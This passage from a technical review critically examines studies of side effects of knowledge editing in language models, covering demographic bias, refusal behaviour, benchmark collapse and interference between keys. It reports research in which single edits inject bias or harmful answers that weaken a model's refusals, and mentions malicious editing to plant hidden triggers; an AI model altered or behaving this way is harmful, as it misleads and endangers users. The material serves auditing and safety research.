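- Other properties of the same person (2,266 edits, 858 of which also have the first test). After an edit to someone's gender, the model has to name their field of work.
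- Free descriptions. The model continues an opening such as "Thomas Joannes Stieltjes's mother tongue is", and readers look for bias in the text.

The researchers used Wikidata's ethnic-group entries to tag people by race and region of origin. They edited GPT-J with constrained fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT, and edited Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and their chat or instruct versions with MEMIT only. The five models date from 2021 to 2023.

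### Confidence about other people

For the first test, Halevy and colleagues calculated

D = P(new object) − P(old object)

before and after the edit, and reported the change, D(after) − D(before). The new object is the correct answer for these test subjects, so a negative change means that the model has become less confident in the truth.

Suppose that before the Stieltjes edit the model gives "English" a probability of 0.60 and "Dutch" 0.05 for Obama. After the edit it gives them 0.50 and 0.15. D has fallen from 0.55 to 0.35, so the change is −0.20. (These numbers are invented. The paper also mentions negative log probabilities, so the units of the published scores are not entirely certain.)

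These are some of the average changes for GPT-J, by race of the test subjects:

| Edited property and editor | Black | East Asian | Jewish | Latine | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship, MEND | −0.10 | −0.22 | 0.03 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Birthplace, MEND | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Birthplace, constrained fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Native language, MEMIT | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
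| Gender, MEND | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The edits harmed facts about some groups more than others, but no group was affected most in every case. Citizenship edits with MEND did the most harm to facts about East Asian and Black people. The regional results were similar, with confidence falling by 0.28 for people from East Asia and 0.20 for people from Africa, but by only 0.02 for North Americans. Birthplace edits showed almost the opposite order, with the largest losses for Jewish and white people and the smallest for East Asians. After MEMIT edits to native language, confidence fell most for western Europeans (0.08).

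The last row shows a flaw in the test. A rise of about 0.9 in every group is far too large to be an improvement in the model's knowledge. More likely, MEND made the model give the new gender to almost everyone. All of the test subjects have that gender, so the error raises their scores. Halevy and colleagues treat any change of zero or more as ideal, but an auditor should also test people for whom the old object is correct, because the same error would lower their scores.

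The paper concludes that gender edits reduced confidence in the genders of Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and African people, but on GPT-J the scores by race rose for every group tested. MEMIT's gender scores are negative in one regional table, but the same numbers are positive in another, and the paper's count of negative results fits the positive version.

### Comparing the five models

Halevy and colleagues compared models by counting the combinations of group and property in which MEMIT lowered the model's confidence. Mistral-7B-instruct did worst, with drops in 33% of combinations for race, 25.7% for region and 37.5% for gender. It had 22 drops in total, compared with 19 for Mistral-7B, 17 for Llama-2-7B, 10 for the chat version of Llama-2-7B and 9 for GPT-J.

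The 37.5% figure comes from three of eight combinations. Even if the eight were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 76%. All three drops were for men, and none exceeded 0.0021.

Like the ignore rate, the count doesn't reflect how large each drop is. GPT-J had the fewest drops, but one of them was 0.08, while the largest significant drop for Mistral-7B-instruct was 0.014. Because each average covers thousands of prompts, a change of 0.0002 can be statistically significant and still make no difference to any user. An auditor should report the size of each change and how many answers it altered.

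### Field of work after a gender edit

The second test is easier to interpret because it measures accuracy. The model is correct if it gives the true field of work a higher probability than every other candidate. For GPT-J, the results were:

| Property edited → property tested | Before | Constrained fine-tuning | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender → work | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Birthplace → work | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
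| Citizenship → work | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Work → citizenship | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Before the edits, the model gave the correct field of work for only about a quarter of these people, so the drops in the first row apply to that quarter. If the test used one question for each of the 290 gender edits, the widest possible 95% interval for the drop is 11 to 23 points for MEMIT and 17 to 27 for MEND. For constrained fine-tuning it is about 0 to 15, so that drop could be due to chance. It is unclear whether the test used one question per edit. The dataset's summary lists 100 prompts per gender edit but only one wording, so some of the questions may be about other people.

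Accuracy on gender stayed between 0.98 and 1 whichever other property changed, but this is only weak evidence that the edits leave gender unaffected. The edits come from CounterFact, where most of the people are white men, and a model can do well on such a set by always answering "male".

With MEMIT, most of the other models lost more than GPT-J did. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

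| Property edited → property tested | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender → work | −17 | −32 | −6 | −31 | −33 |
| Birthplace → work | −10 | −38 | −2 | −29 | −29 |
| Citizenship → work | −5 | −31 | +4 | −34 | −22 |
| Work → citizenship | −8 | −15 | −2 | −16 | −21 |

The Llama-2 chat model looks robust, but the paper reports accuracy before editing only for GPT-J. If the Llama-2 model answered few questions correctly before editing, its accuracy could not have fallen much.

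The tables support a weaker claim than Halevy and colleagues' conclusion that these results show strong gender and nationality biases. Gender edits were not consistently the most harmful. Editing birthplace on Llama-2-7B and citizenship on Mistral-7B lowered accuracy on field of work more than editing gender did. Accuracy also doesn't measure which wrong answers replaced the right ones, so a model that changes a woman's field from physics to chemistry loses as much accuracy as one that changes it to childcare.

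### Sexism and xenophobia in free descriptions

The strongest evidence of stereotyping comes from the free descriptions. Three raters in the United States compared 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J wrote before and after a MEMIT edit. For each of seven flaws they gave −1 if the flaw was more present before the edit, +1 if it was more present afterwards, and 0 if there was no difference. These are the averages for five of them:

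| Property edited | Pairs | Sexism | Xenophobia | Injected religion | Racism | Classism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74 | 0.509 | −0.009 | −0.005 | −0.014 | 0.005 |
| Citizenship | 91 | 0.004 | 0.172 | 0.081 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| Field of work | 87 | 0.027 | −0.008 | 0.023 | 0.004 | −0.004 |

The sexism score is unlikely to be due to the small sample. If each of the 74 pairs counts as one observation, the widest possible 95% interval is about 0.31 to 0.71. The citizenship scores are much smaller, though statistically significant according to the paper.

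After an edit changed the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow's gender, GPT-J described him as "a female cat". The raters often saw the model refer to people as animals or objects after edits from male to female. When an edit changed the mathematician Michel Chasles from French to stateless, the model called him a legal concept that emerged after the Holocaust.

But the comparison has two weaknesses. First, most of the gender edits went from male to female, so the first text in a pair usually described a man and the second a woman. The raters' definition of sexism was mainly about women, and included linking them with certain professions or dwelling on their family life. A text about a man can hardly do either, so the score would probably have risen even if editing had changed nothing but the gender. The citizenship edits were just as lopsided, mostly going from European countries to Asian,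 Middle Eastern or African ones. Second, the raters knew what the edit was and which text came first.

A fairer baseline would be the unedited model's descriptions of women in similar professions. If those are equally sexist, the edit has exposed a bias that the model already had. The bias would still matter to someone who uses an editor to correct a transgender woman's recorded gender, but a different editor would not fix it.

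Halevy and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate about 59,000 pairs. For MEMIT, its ratings showed a rise in xenophobia (0.192) similar to the human score, but almost no rise in sexism (0.005). The sexism figure averages over edits to different properties, which would make an effect confined to gender edits look smaller. The check on GPT-3.5's ratings was lenient, because it counted a rating as correct if it matched any of the three people's ratings. An auditor who uses a model as a judge should report its scores separately for each edited property.

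### General damage or a shift towards stereotypes

Two processes could produce uneven results. In the first, an edit disturbs everything a little, and the model loses the facts it held least firmly. If the training text contained less about African people than about North Americans, the model would lose more facts about African people, even if the edit had nothing to do with Africa. Halevy and colleagues suggest something like this when they attribute the stability of facts about North Americans to the amount of training data. In the second process, the edit makes the model apply a stereotype, so that changing a person's gender also changes the profession the model gives for them.

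A control edit can help distinguish general damage from stereotyping after an edit to someone's gender. The control changes a non-demographic fact about the same person, such as a scientist's employer. If the damage is general, the control should do about as much harm as the gender edit, as should random noise with the same update norm, and the wrong answers should scatter over many fields. If the model is applying a stereotype, the gender edit should do more harm than the control, and the errors should cluster in stereotyped fields.

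Seesaw-CF has no control of this kind. The closest substitute is its edits to people's field of work, which lowered accuracy on citizenship in all five models. With MEND on GPT-J, accuracy dropped by 17 points. General damage to a person's other facts therefore probably explains part of the loss after gender edits, which is consistent with the tests of other facts about edited subjects. It is unknown how much of the loss is due to stereotypes.

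### One biased statement

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker could make a model less fair with a single deliberately biased edit, such as one that makes it describe the "poor performer in math" as female. The researchers then asked the edited models ambiguous questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark. One question mentions a girl and a boy in a maths class and asks which is the poor performer. The only justified answer is "unknown", and the Bias Score is the percentage of answers that name someone instead.

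These are the average scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after one statement about gender, over five different statements:

| Topic of the questions | Unedited | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | Statement in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.8 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Race | 29.6 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| Religion | 68.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 59.9 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
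| Disability | 78.7 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 77.6 |

Editing a statement about women into the model raised the score on questions about race by more than 20 points, while putting the same kind of statement in the prompt had little effect. Benchmark scores barely changed after bias-injecting ROME edits. Accuracy averaged 62.0% on BoolQ (62.4% before), 35.9% on Natural Questions (35.8%) and 85.4% on an inference test (85.0%). GSM8K stayed at 99.6%, but that score is implausibly high for this model and should be given little weight.

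The effect varied between statements. For ROME on questions about race, the standard deviation over the five statements was 11.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 36 points for the average rise. Only 27 questions were about race, so the average rise amounts to about six changed answers.

The score is also a doubtful measure of bias. Chen and colleagues counted any definite answer as biased, whether or not it matched a stereotype. Each edit replaced the answer "unknown" with a group, so it may only have taught the model to stop answering "unknown". That would raise the score on race, religion and sexual orientation without any new prejudice. Chen and colleagues compared the biased edits with ordinary factual corrections on the general benchmarks but not on BBQ, where the comparison would have helped most. A useful control would replace "unknown" with a harmless answer, such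 as a made-up person's favourite colour. The auditor should also count how many definite answers match the stereotype and how many contradict it.

### Evidence from newer work

*BiasEdit* (2025) uses model editing to reduce stereotypes. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) reports results more relevant to side effects. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues made ten sequential zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B with ROME and searched for differences in free text without deciding beforehand what to look for.

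Their method groups similar prompts and has one language model describe how the two versions' answers differ within each group. A second language model then uses each description to score new answers, but isn't told which version wrote them. The researchers keep a description only if its scores separate the two versions after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

On BOLD, a set of prompts designed to bring out stereotypes, an average of 37 of 50 descriptions passed. For pairs with one answer from each version of the model, the scores ordered the two correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to one description, the original model mostly presented people as entertainers, while the edited model often presented them as political figures with links to the USSR or Albania. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. A standard yes-or-no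 test of the model's attitudes showed almost no change.

This looks like the content of the edits showing up in descriptions of unrelated people, which general damage alone would not explain. It isn't evidence of demographic bias, because Pope and colleagues did not compare groups of people. But researchers could apply their method to each group separately, and it can find problems that a fixed list of flaws would miss. The method costs about nine US cents per description.

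### Reporting results by group

An auditor can adapt Seesaw-CF as follows:

1. Choose the groups and the stereotyped answers before editing, and record how each person was assigned to a group.
2. Make equal numbers of edits in each direction, such as male to female and female to male.
3. Pair each edit with a non-demographic edit to the same person, on a fresh copy of the model, with a similar update norm.
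4. Ask about the edited person's other properties, and about other people who have the old object, the new object or neither. Keep only questions that the unedited model answers correctly, and report how many remain in each group.
5. For each group, report the answers lost after both edits, the difference with its interval, and the share of errors that match a stereotype.
6. Collect free descriptions from the edited model and from the unedited model writing about real members of the group. Mix them and have people rate them without knowing which is which.

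The control edit can change the conclusion completely. In this invented example, the auditor tests a gender edit on two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the unedited model got right | 300 | 120 |
| Lost after the gender edit | 36 (12%) | 24 (20%) |
| Lost after the control edit | 24 (8%) | 18 (15%) |
| Lost only after the gender edit | 20 | 12 |
| Lost only after the control edit | 8 | 6 |
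| Extra loss from the gender edit | 4.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 95% interval | 0.6 to 7.4 | −1.9 to 11.9 |

Group B lost 8 points more than group A after the gender edit and 7 points more after the control edit, so only 1 point of the gap is specific to gender, with an interval from −6.7 to 8.7. The auditor should report that editing harms group B more, and that the test was too small to show whether gender edits add to the gap.

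These intervals use the paired formula from the benchmark comparison, so they are too narrow when one edit supplies many questions. To allow for this, the auditor can randomly draw as many whole edits as the original test had, with replacement, and recalculate the gap between the groups. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With many groups and properties, the intervals also need to be wider to limit false alarms, as with multiple benchmarks.

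## Checking refusals and other safety behaviour

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse dangerous requests by changing the same weights that hold its facts, so a factual edit could disturb those refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base model and found that refusals in the instruct version depend on different internal features from the base model's. Results from an edited base model may therefore not apply to the chat model, so an auditor has to test the chat model itself.

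An ordinary edit could plausibly change refusals in two ways. First, it could affect requests that mention the edited subject. If ROME changes the inventor of dynamite, for example, the model gets a new value whenever a request mentions dynamite. That value was optimised mainly to make the model name the new inventor, so if the old value also helped the model recognise dangerous requests, the new one may do so less well. Second, most edits teach a model to give a short, direct answer, and after many of them a chat model might immediately answer requests it used to decline.

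*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes research on attackers who use editing to plant misinformation, weaken safeguards or install hidden triggers. An auditor of factual edits needs to know what happens when nobody intends harm, but there is much less evidence about that than about deliberate misuse.

### Edits that contained harmful answers

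The best-known study falls between the two questions. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make single edits to Llama-2-7B-chat. Each edit paired a harmful question with a harmful answer written by a less cautious model. They then asked the edited model other harmful questions, some on the same topic as the edit and some not. GPT-4 judged whether each answer raised ethical concerns.

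These are the shares of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful on NicheHazardQA, a set of about 500 questions that the researchers built:

| Topic of the edit | Same topic, before | Same topic, after | Other topics, before | Other topics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 24.6% | 53.4% | 35.4% | 38.1% |
| Fake news | 30.1% | 66.0% | 30.4% | 34.5% |
| Violence | 30.7% | 52.5% | 33.3% | 35.4% |
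| Conspiracy theories | 19.5% | 67.3% | 38.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulating learners | 30.7% | 38.4% | 24.3% | 29.1% |
| Weapons technology | 35.3% | 74.3% | 26.4% | 28.5% |
| Average | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.4% | 33.8% |

The average rose by 30 points within the topic of the edit but by only 2 points across topics. Even the 4-point rise on other topics after the fake-news edit could be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 24 of 148 questions changing from harmless to harmful answers and 18 changing the other way, which gives a 95% interval of −4.5 to 12.6 points.

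A second dataset, HarmfulQA, has ten broader topics, such as mathematics and health. On this dataset, the average rose from 21.7% to 24.8% within topics and from 21.9% to 22.2% across them. A third set of about 190 questions on mixed subjects gives the clearest sign of wider spread. Harmful answers there rose from 3.7% to 7.9%, with an interval of 1.0 to 7.4 points for the increase.

Hazra and colleagues describe their edits as accurate but sensitive information, but each edit also put a harmful answer where the model might have refused. Some of the test questions contain the same phrase as the edited subject, so ROME would return the new value for them too. Part of the rise within topics therefore comes from the edit carrying over to similar requests, which is closer to paraphrase success than to a side effect.

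The results across topics are more relevant to someone who edits ordinary facts, and they show little change. But they come from edits with harmful answers, so they don't show what an ordinary edit, such as one about the Louvre, would do. A better test would compare neutral facts about harmless subjects with neutral facts about sensitive ones, such as the inventor of dynamite. If only the second group changed refusals, the change would be due to the subject.

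### Other models and the noise in the measurements

The rise within topics was much smaller in the other combinations that Hazra and colleagues tested on NicheHazardQA:

| Model and editor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MEMIT | 28.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-7B-it, ROME | 16.2% | 24.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ROME | 30.0% | 32.8% |

These averages combine large increases and large decreases. On Mistral, harmful answers about hate speech rose from 11.0% to 39.4%, while those about fake news fell from 47.2% to 23.5%. Each topic's result seems to come from one randomly chosen edit, so a different edit might have given a different result.

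The measurements are also noisy. Unedited Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful answers to 19.5% of the conspiracy questions in the ROME experiment and 33.3% in the MEMIT experiment, and editing can't explain this 14-point difference. The instructions given to GPT-4 may also have been too broad, because an answer can raise an ethical concern without helping anyone do harm.

The paper's main summary statistic is the share of answers that changed from harmless to harmful, which leaves out changes in the other direction. When the researchers added an instruction to reason step by step, 13.2% of answers became harmful after MEMIT edits. But the overall rate of harmful answers barely changed, from 19.9% to 19.7%, because about as many answers became harmless. An auditor should report changes in both directions.

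General damage is an unlikely explanation for the large rises in harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-chat. Its MMLU score was 46.9% before editing, and the published scores after editing were all within half a point of that. A model can therefore answer more harmful questions while its MMLU score barely changes.

### Later measurements on Llama-2

Banerjee's doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2025), extended the experiment. Banerjee also co-authored the earlier study, so this is not an independent replication. The test set had 7,745 harmful questions in seven areas of technology, and the edits again contained harmful answers.

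For Llama-2-7B-chat, the average share of harmful text answers rose from 24.1% to 29.1% after ROME edits. The share rose 16 points for social media but fell 4 points for cyber security. General ability barely changed. In the two edited models that Banerjee checked, MMLU scores fell from 45.2% to between 44.7% and 44.9%.

The thesis also gives a much larger figure, a rise from 18.9% to 56.66% in the gap between the rate of harmful answers in a structured format and the rate in ordinary text. This rise does not measure the effect of editing, because the first number matches the average gap for four unedited models and the second matches the gap for edited Llama-2-7B alone. For Llama-2-7B, the gap fell slightly after editing, from 58.5 to 56.6 points.

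The results for the other two edited models need checking. Before editing, Llama-2-13B gave harmful text answers to 9.7% of the questions and Mistral-7B to 66.0%. After editing, the rates were 30.4% and 32.4%. On every topic, all three edited models were within 3.5 points of one another, and models this different would rarely agree so closely. Every published score for the edited Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B is also a multiple of half a point, which is unlikely for tests of about a thousand questions each.

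### Truthfulness and toxicity after ordinary edits

In their 2024 study of benchmark scores, Li and colleagues also ran two safety tests after sequential edits to ordinary facts from CounterFact. TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In ToxiGen, the model classifies statements as hateful or not. Neither test includes requests that a model should refuse, so the results don't show whether the edits affect refusals.

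The researchers tested ROME, MEMIT, PMET, MEND and KN with up to 1,000 edits, and concluded that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. The table gives some results for instruction-tuned models, with MMLU scores to show when general ability fell.

| Model and editor | Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0 | 39.2% | 49.0% | 53.5% |
| with ROME | 20 | 38.7% | 47.4% | 53.1% |
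| with ROME | 50 | 26.4% | 45.0% | 41.2% |
| with ROME | 100 | 28.3% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| with MEMIT | 50 | 38.1% | 47.7% | 53.3% |
| with MEMIT | 100 | 23.5% | 58.4% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0 | 30.2% | 51.8% | 45.2% |
| with MEMIT | 50 | 28.2% | 51.5% | 46.8% |
| with MEMIT | 100 | 24.7% | 49.0% | 44.9% |

On Mistral, scores for truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and general ability (MMLU) both fell by about 12 points after 50 ROME edits. With MEMIT, both scores held up at 50 edits but had collapsed by 100. This pattern suggests that the edits cause general damage, with no sign that safety is especially fragile.

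Llama-2-7B-chat is an exception. After 100 MEMIT edits, it lost 5.5 points on TruthfulQA but almost nothing on MMLU. Even the widest possible 95% interval for the TruthfulQA drop, 0.4 to 10.6 points, excludes zero. But a model needs factual knowledge to reject a misconception, so the drop could be a loss of knowledge that MMLU didn't detect. The drop is not evidence that the model became more willing to help with dangerous requests.

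After 1,000 MEND edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, scores had fallen only slightly, from 30.2% to 29.5% on TruthfulQA and from 51.8% to 50.6% on ToxiGen. Given the conflicting results on MEND, the edits may not have accumulated as intended, in which case these scores would be little evidence about its safety.

### Why a collapsed model can look safer

When the number of ROME edits increased from 50 to 100, Mistral's MMLU score fell from 41.2% to 18.8%, but its scores on both safety tests rose. Li and colleagues saw such improvements with several editors and suggested that the gains came from severe damage to the model's knowledge.

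A model ruined by editing can appear to improve on a safety benchmark. Llama-2-7B scored 42.8% on ToxiGen before editing. Ten KN edits ruined the model, and it then scored 43.3%. After 50 edits it scored 56.7%, an apparent improvement of 14 points over the unedited model, although it could no longer form sentences. The ruined model's two scores add up to 100%, as they would if it gave the same answer to every question after ten edits and the other answer to every question after 50.

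ToxiGen allows this because, unlike MMLU in these experiments, it compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so even a ruined model always chooses one.

Refusal tests have the same problem, and the direction of the error depends on what the auditor counts. A collapsed model can't write useful instructions, so it gives fewer harmful answers and looks safer. But if the auditor counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that", the model looks less safe, because it can't write a polite refusal either.

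In this invented example, an auditor sends 200 harmful requests to an unedited model and two edited ones:

| Result | Unedited | Collapsed | Weaker refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent refusal | 180 | 20 | 130 |
| Coherent harmful answer | 10 | 2 | 56 |
| Other coherent answer | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Incoherent text | 0 | 170 | 2 |
| Harmful answers, share of all | 5% | 1% | 28% |
| Refusals, share of all | 90% | 10% | 65% |

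The collapsed model has the lowest rates of both harmful answers and refusals. Scoring coherence separately shows why, since 170 of its 200 outputs are gibberish. Recalculating the rates without the gibberish would not be a good solution, because only 30 answers would remain and the requests that still produced coherent text may not be typical. It is better to report all four counts and draw no conclusion about safety from a model whose outputs are mostly incoherent.

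Models still collapse often enough in newer tests to matter. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical edits, found that ROME and MEMIT reduced a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to about 0% on two general benchmarks after 50 edits. With AlphaEdit, the model still solved 62.2% of GSM8K problems after 100 edits. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), every editor tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually declined over long sequences of edits, though at different points. Comparing refusal rates after a fixed number of edits could therefore mean comparing a working model with a collapsed one.

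### Harmless edits and excessive refusal

Pope and colleagues provide the most suggestive recent evidence about harmless edits. They found that after ten zsRE edits, the model drifted towards Soviet and Albanian politics, endorsed dominance more often and was more willing to justify harm or deception. It also tended to turn conversations into assessments, with rating scales and diagnostic labels. They suspect that the question format of the edits caused this, which would be an example of edits changing a model's general style.

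These differences appeared in answers to statements about personality and values. On average, 41 of 135 descriptions passed the statistical test, but the number varied considerably between runs. The method does not always find differences, as it found none on these prompts in a model that another group had trained to forget Harry Potter. But the claim about harm and deception comes from a language model's summary of the descriptions, and the researchers did not test that summary statistically. They also used a base model and sent it no requests designed to test refusals. The result is a good reason to test refusals in a chat model, but it can't predict the outcome.

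An edit could also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such refusals to safety training. The harmful requests used in training also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to that wording too. A factual edit might link its subject to wording that triggers refusal. For example, if an edit changes a factory's product from paint to explosives, the model might refuse to give the factory's opening hours. There seem to be no published measurements of how often ordinary fact edits cause excessive refusal.

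An auditor can test for both kinds of change with the following procedure:

1. Collect harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming ("How do I shoot a portrait in low light?") and ordinary requests. Some of each should mention the edited subject.
2. Format them as real users' messages would reach the model, including any standing instructions from the operator.
3. Run the unedited model twice, then run the edited model. Use the same sampling settings throughout.
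4. Mix the outputs and have one person rate coherence while another rates refusal and harm, without telling either which model wrote them.
5. Report the four counts for each type of request, and the number of answers that changed in each direction.

In a long sequence of edits, the auditor should run this test at the same points as the perplexity and benchmark checks. If refusals change while the other scores stay steady, the edits have probably affected safety behaviour specifically. If all the scores change together, the refusal rate adds little information beyond the earlier checks.

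## Tracing why an edit disturbs unrelated knowledge

The checks so far can show which behaviour an edit has changed, but not why. For ROME and related editors, the update formula provides part of the explanation. An edit changes the weights for one subject's key, and the keys of all other subjects pass through the same weights.

### How far one edit moves another key

Let k be the edited subject's key and k′ the key of something unrelated. Multiplying ROME's new matrix W′ by k′ and subtracting the old output shows that k′ receives a fraction p of the change made for the edited subject:

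W′k′ − Wk′ = (v∗ − Wk) × p(k, k′)

p(k, k′) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

If p is 0, the edit doesn't change this layer's output for k′. If p is 1, the output changes by the full amount, and if p is negative, it changes in the opposite direction.

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the effect of C. Suppose k = (3, 1) and C is a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1, so ordinary keys are typically three times as large in the first direction as in the second. Then:

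- C⁻¹k = (3/9, 1/1) = (1/3, 1)
- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1/3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2
- for k′ = (3, −1), p = (1/3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / 2 = 0
- for k′ = (0, 2), p = (1/3 × 0 + 1 × 2) / 2 = 1

To see what C contributes, we can replace it with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike:

| Other key k′ | p with C | p with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0.2 |

The key (3, −1) resembles k mainly in the common direction. Weighting by C discounts that resemblance, so the edit does not affect this key. The key (0, 2) gets the full change because it lies entirely in the rare direction, which the edit relies on. Weighting by C therefore protects keys in common directions but can leave keys in rare directions exposed to the edit.

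If C describes ordinary keys correctly, weighting by C gives this edit the lowest possible mean of p² over those keys, 0.5, compared with 0.82 for the identity. But a direction that is rare in the sample may be common in someone's use of the model. Kwon and colleagues' result fits this account, since MEMIT did less harm to programming when it protected the model's training mixture instead of Wikipedia text.

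### How interference accumulates

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extends the formula to sequences of edits. After n edits, the output for an unrelated key has moved by the sum of each edit's change multiplied by that edit's p. Every edit also interferes with the facts edited before it, so the first fact in a sequence gets the most interference and the last gets none.

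Hu and colleagues argue that this interference grows linearly with the number of edits and tends to infinity. This linear growth is the worst case, in which all the changes point the same way. If 100 edits each move an output by 0.05, the total movement is 5 when they all point the same way, but typically about 0.5 when their directions are unrelated.

In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) calculated 500 of the vectors that MEMIT uses to encode new facts in Llama-2-7B. The vectors were more alike when MEMIT calculated them from a layer's full internal state, as it normally does, than when it used the feed-forward output alone. The more alike the vectors are, the more the changes from successive edits add up. Their length may matter too, since vectors calculated from the attention output alone were longer than those from the feed-forward output.

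Li and Chu also tracked the norm of the edited layer's weights over sequential edits to the same model:

| Edits | Weight norm, ROME | Weight norm, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117.1 | 116.6 |
| 10 | 118.3 | 116.9 |
| 50 | 142.6 | 118.3 |
| 100 | 269.5 | 121.7 |
| 500 | – | 6,307.3 |
| 1,000 | – | 9,291.1 |

The jumps occur at about the same points as the drops in Li and colleagues' MMLU scores for this model. Under MEMIT, later updates must have been much larger than early ones. If every hundred edits had changed the weights as much as the first hundred, the norm would have been only about 200 after 500 edits, even if all the changes had pointed in the same direction. One likely reason is that each new edit starts from outputs that earlier edits have displaced, so the gap v∗ − Wk widens.

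### Measured overlap between keys

Interference would disappear if p were zero for every pair of different keys. Hu and colleagues connect this condition to superposition, which occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A three-dimensional space has room for only three mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents six features in it, some of their directions must overlap.

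To measure the overlap, they took the keys of 128 CounterFact subjects and calculated p for every pair in every layer of 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every layer had some overlap. Most values were close to zero, but the distribution had heavy tails, with a few pairs overlapping far more than the rest.

The concentration near zero is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. We can rewrite p by multiplying both keys by C^(−1/2), a step called whitening, and then comparing their directions. Whitening evens out how much the keys use each direction. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated whitened keys typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01. Hu and colleagues found that the angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees after whitening but not before, so whitening itself probably produced much of the pattern.

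The pairs in the tails are more informative. In the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a p above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a p of 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues attribute these high values to related meanings. They expect that editing this layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's.

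Shared spelling is a simpler explanation. Both members of each pair probably end in the same token, and in the first layer a token's key contains little information about the words before it. If so, these pairs are evidence that edits can spread through shared names. However, ROME and MEMIT usually edit later layers, where the keys contain more context and different pairs overlap.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that larger models have less overlap. They base this on kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families. But kurtosis depends only on a distribution's shape, so doubling every p would double the interference and leave the kurtosis unchanged. The average of p², or the share of pairs with p above some threshold, would be a better summary. The conclusion also fits poorly with Li and colleagues'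 results for Pythia, where the two largest models were among the worst affected by ten ROME edits.

### Representation shattering

A model can answer questions about days or months partly because it arranges them in order internally. An edit that disturbs the arrangement could then harm many facts at once. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a small model for which they knew every fact.

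They arranged the same 2,048 numbered entities in three random circular orders. In each order, eight relations connected an entity to its neighbours one to four places away, clockwise and anticlockwise. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these relations. For example, a walk could include "entity 1, four places clockwise in order I, entity 4" if entity 4 was four places clockwise from entity 1 in that order. Some facts appeared in only one direction, so the model had to infer the reverse.

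Before editing, the model recalled 94–99% of the facts it had seen and did equally well on the reversed ones. It also correctly combined two relations in 79–94% of cases. Nishi and colleagues then mapped its internal states with Isomap, which tries to preserve distances along a curved surface. For any one relation, the entities formed a ring in the correct order.

Next, they edited single facts with ROME. Correcting a wrong answer lowered recall by about 22 percentage points on average, including recall of facts in the two orders that the edit didn't concern. They also replaced correct answers with false ones one to four places away, making 25 edits at each distance.

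To measure the damage to the map, they calculated the distance between every pair of entities before the edit (D₀) and after it (D₁):

R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is zero if every distance stays the same. The table shows R and the change in recall, in percentage points, for an order that the editor neither targeted nor tried to protect.

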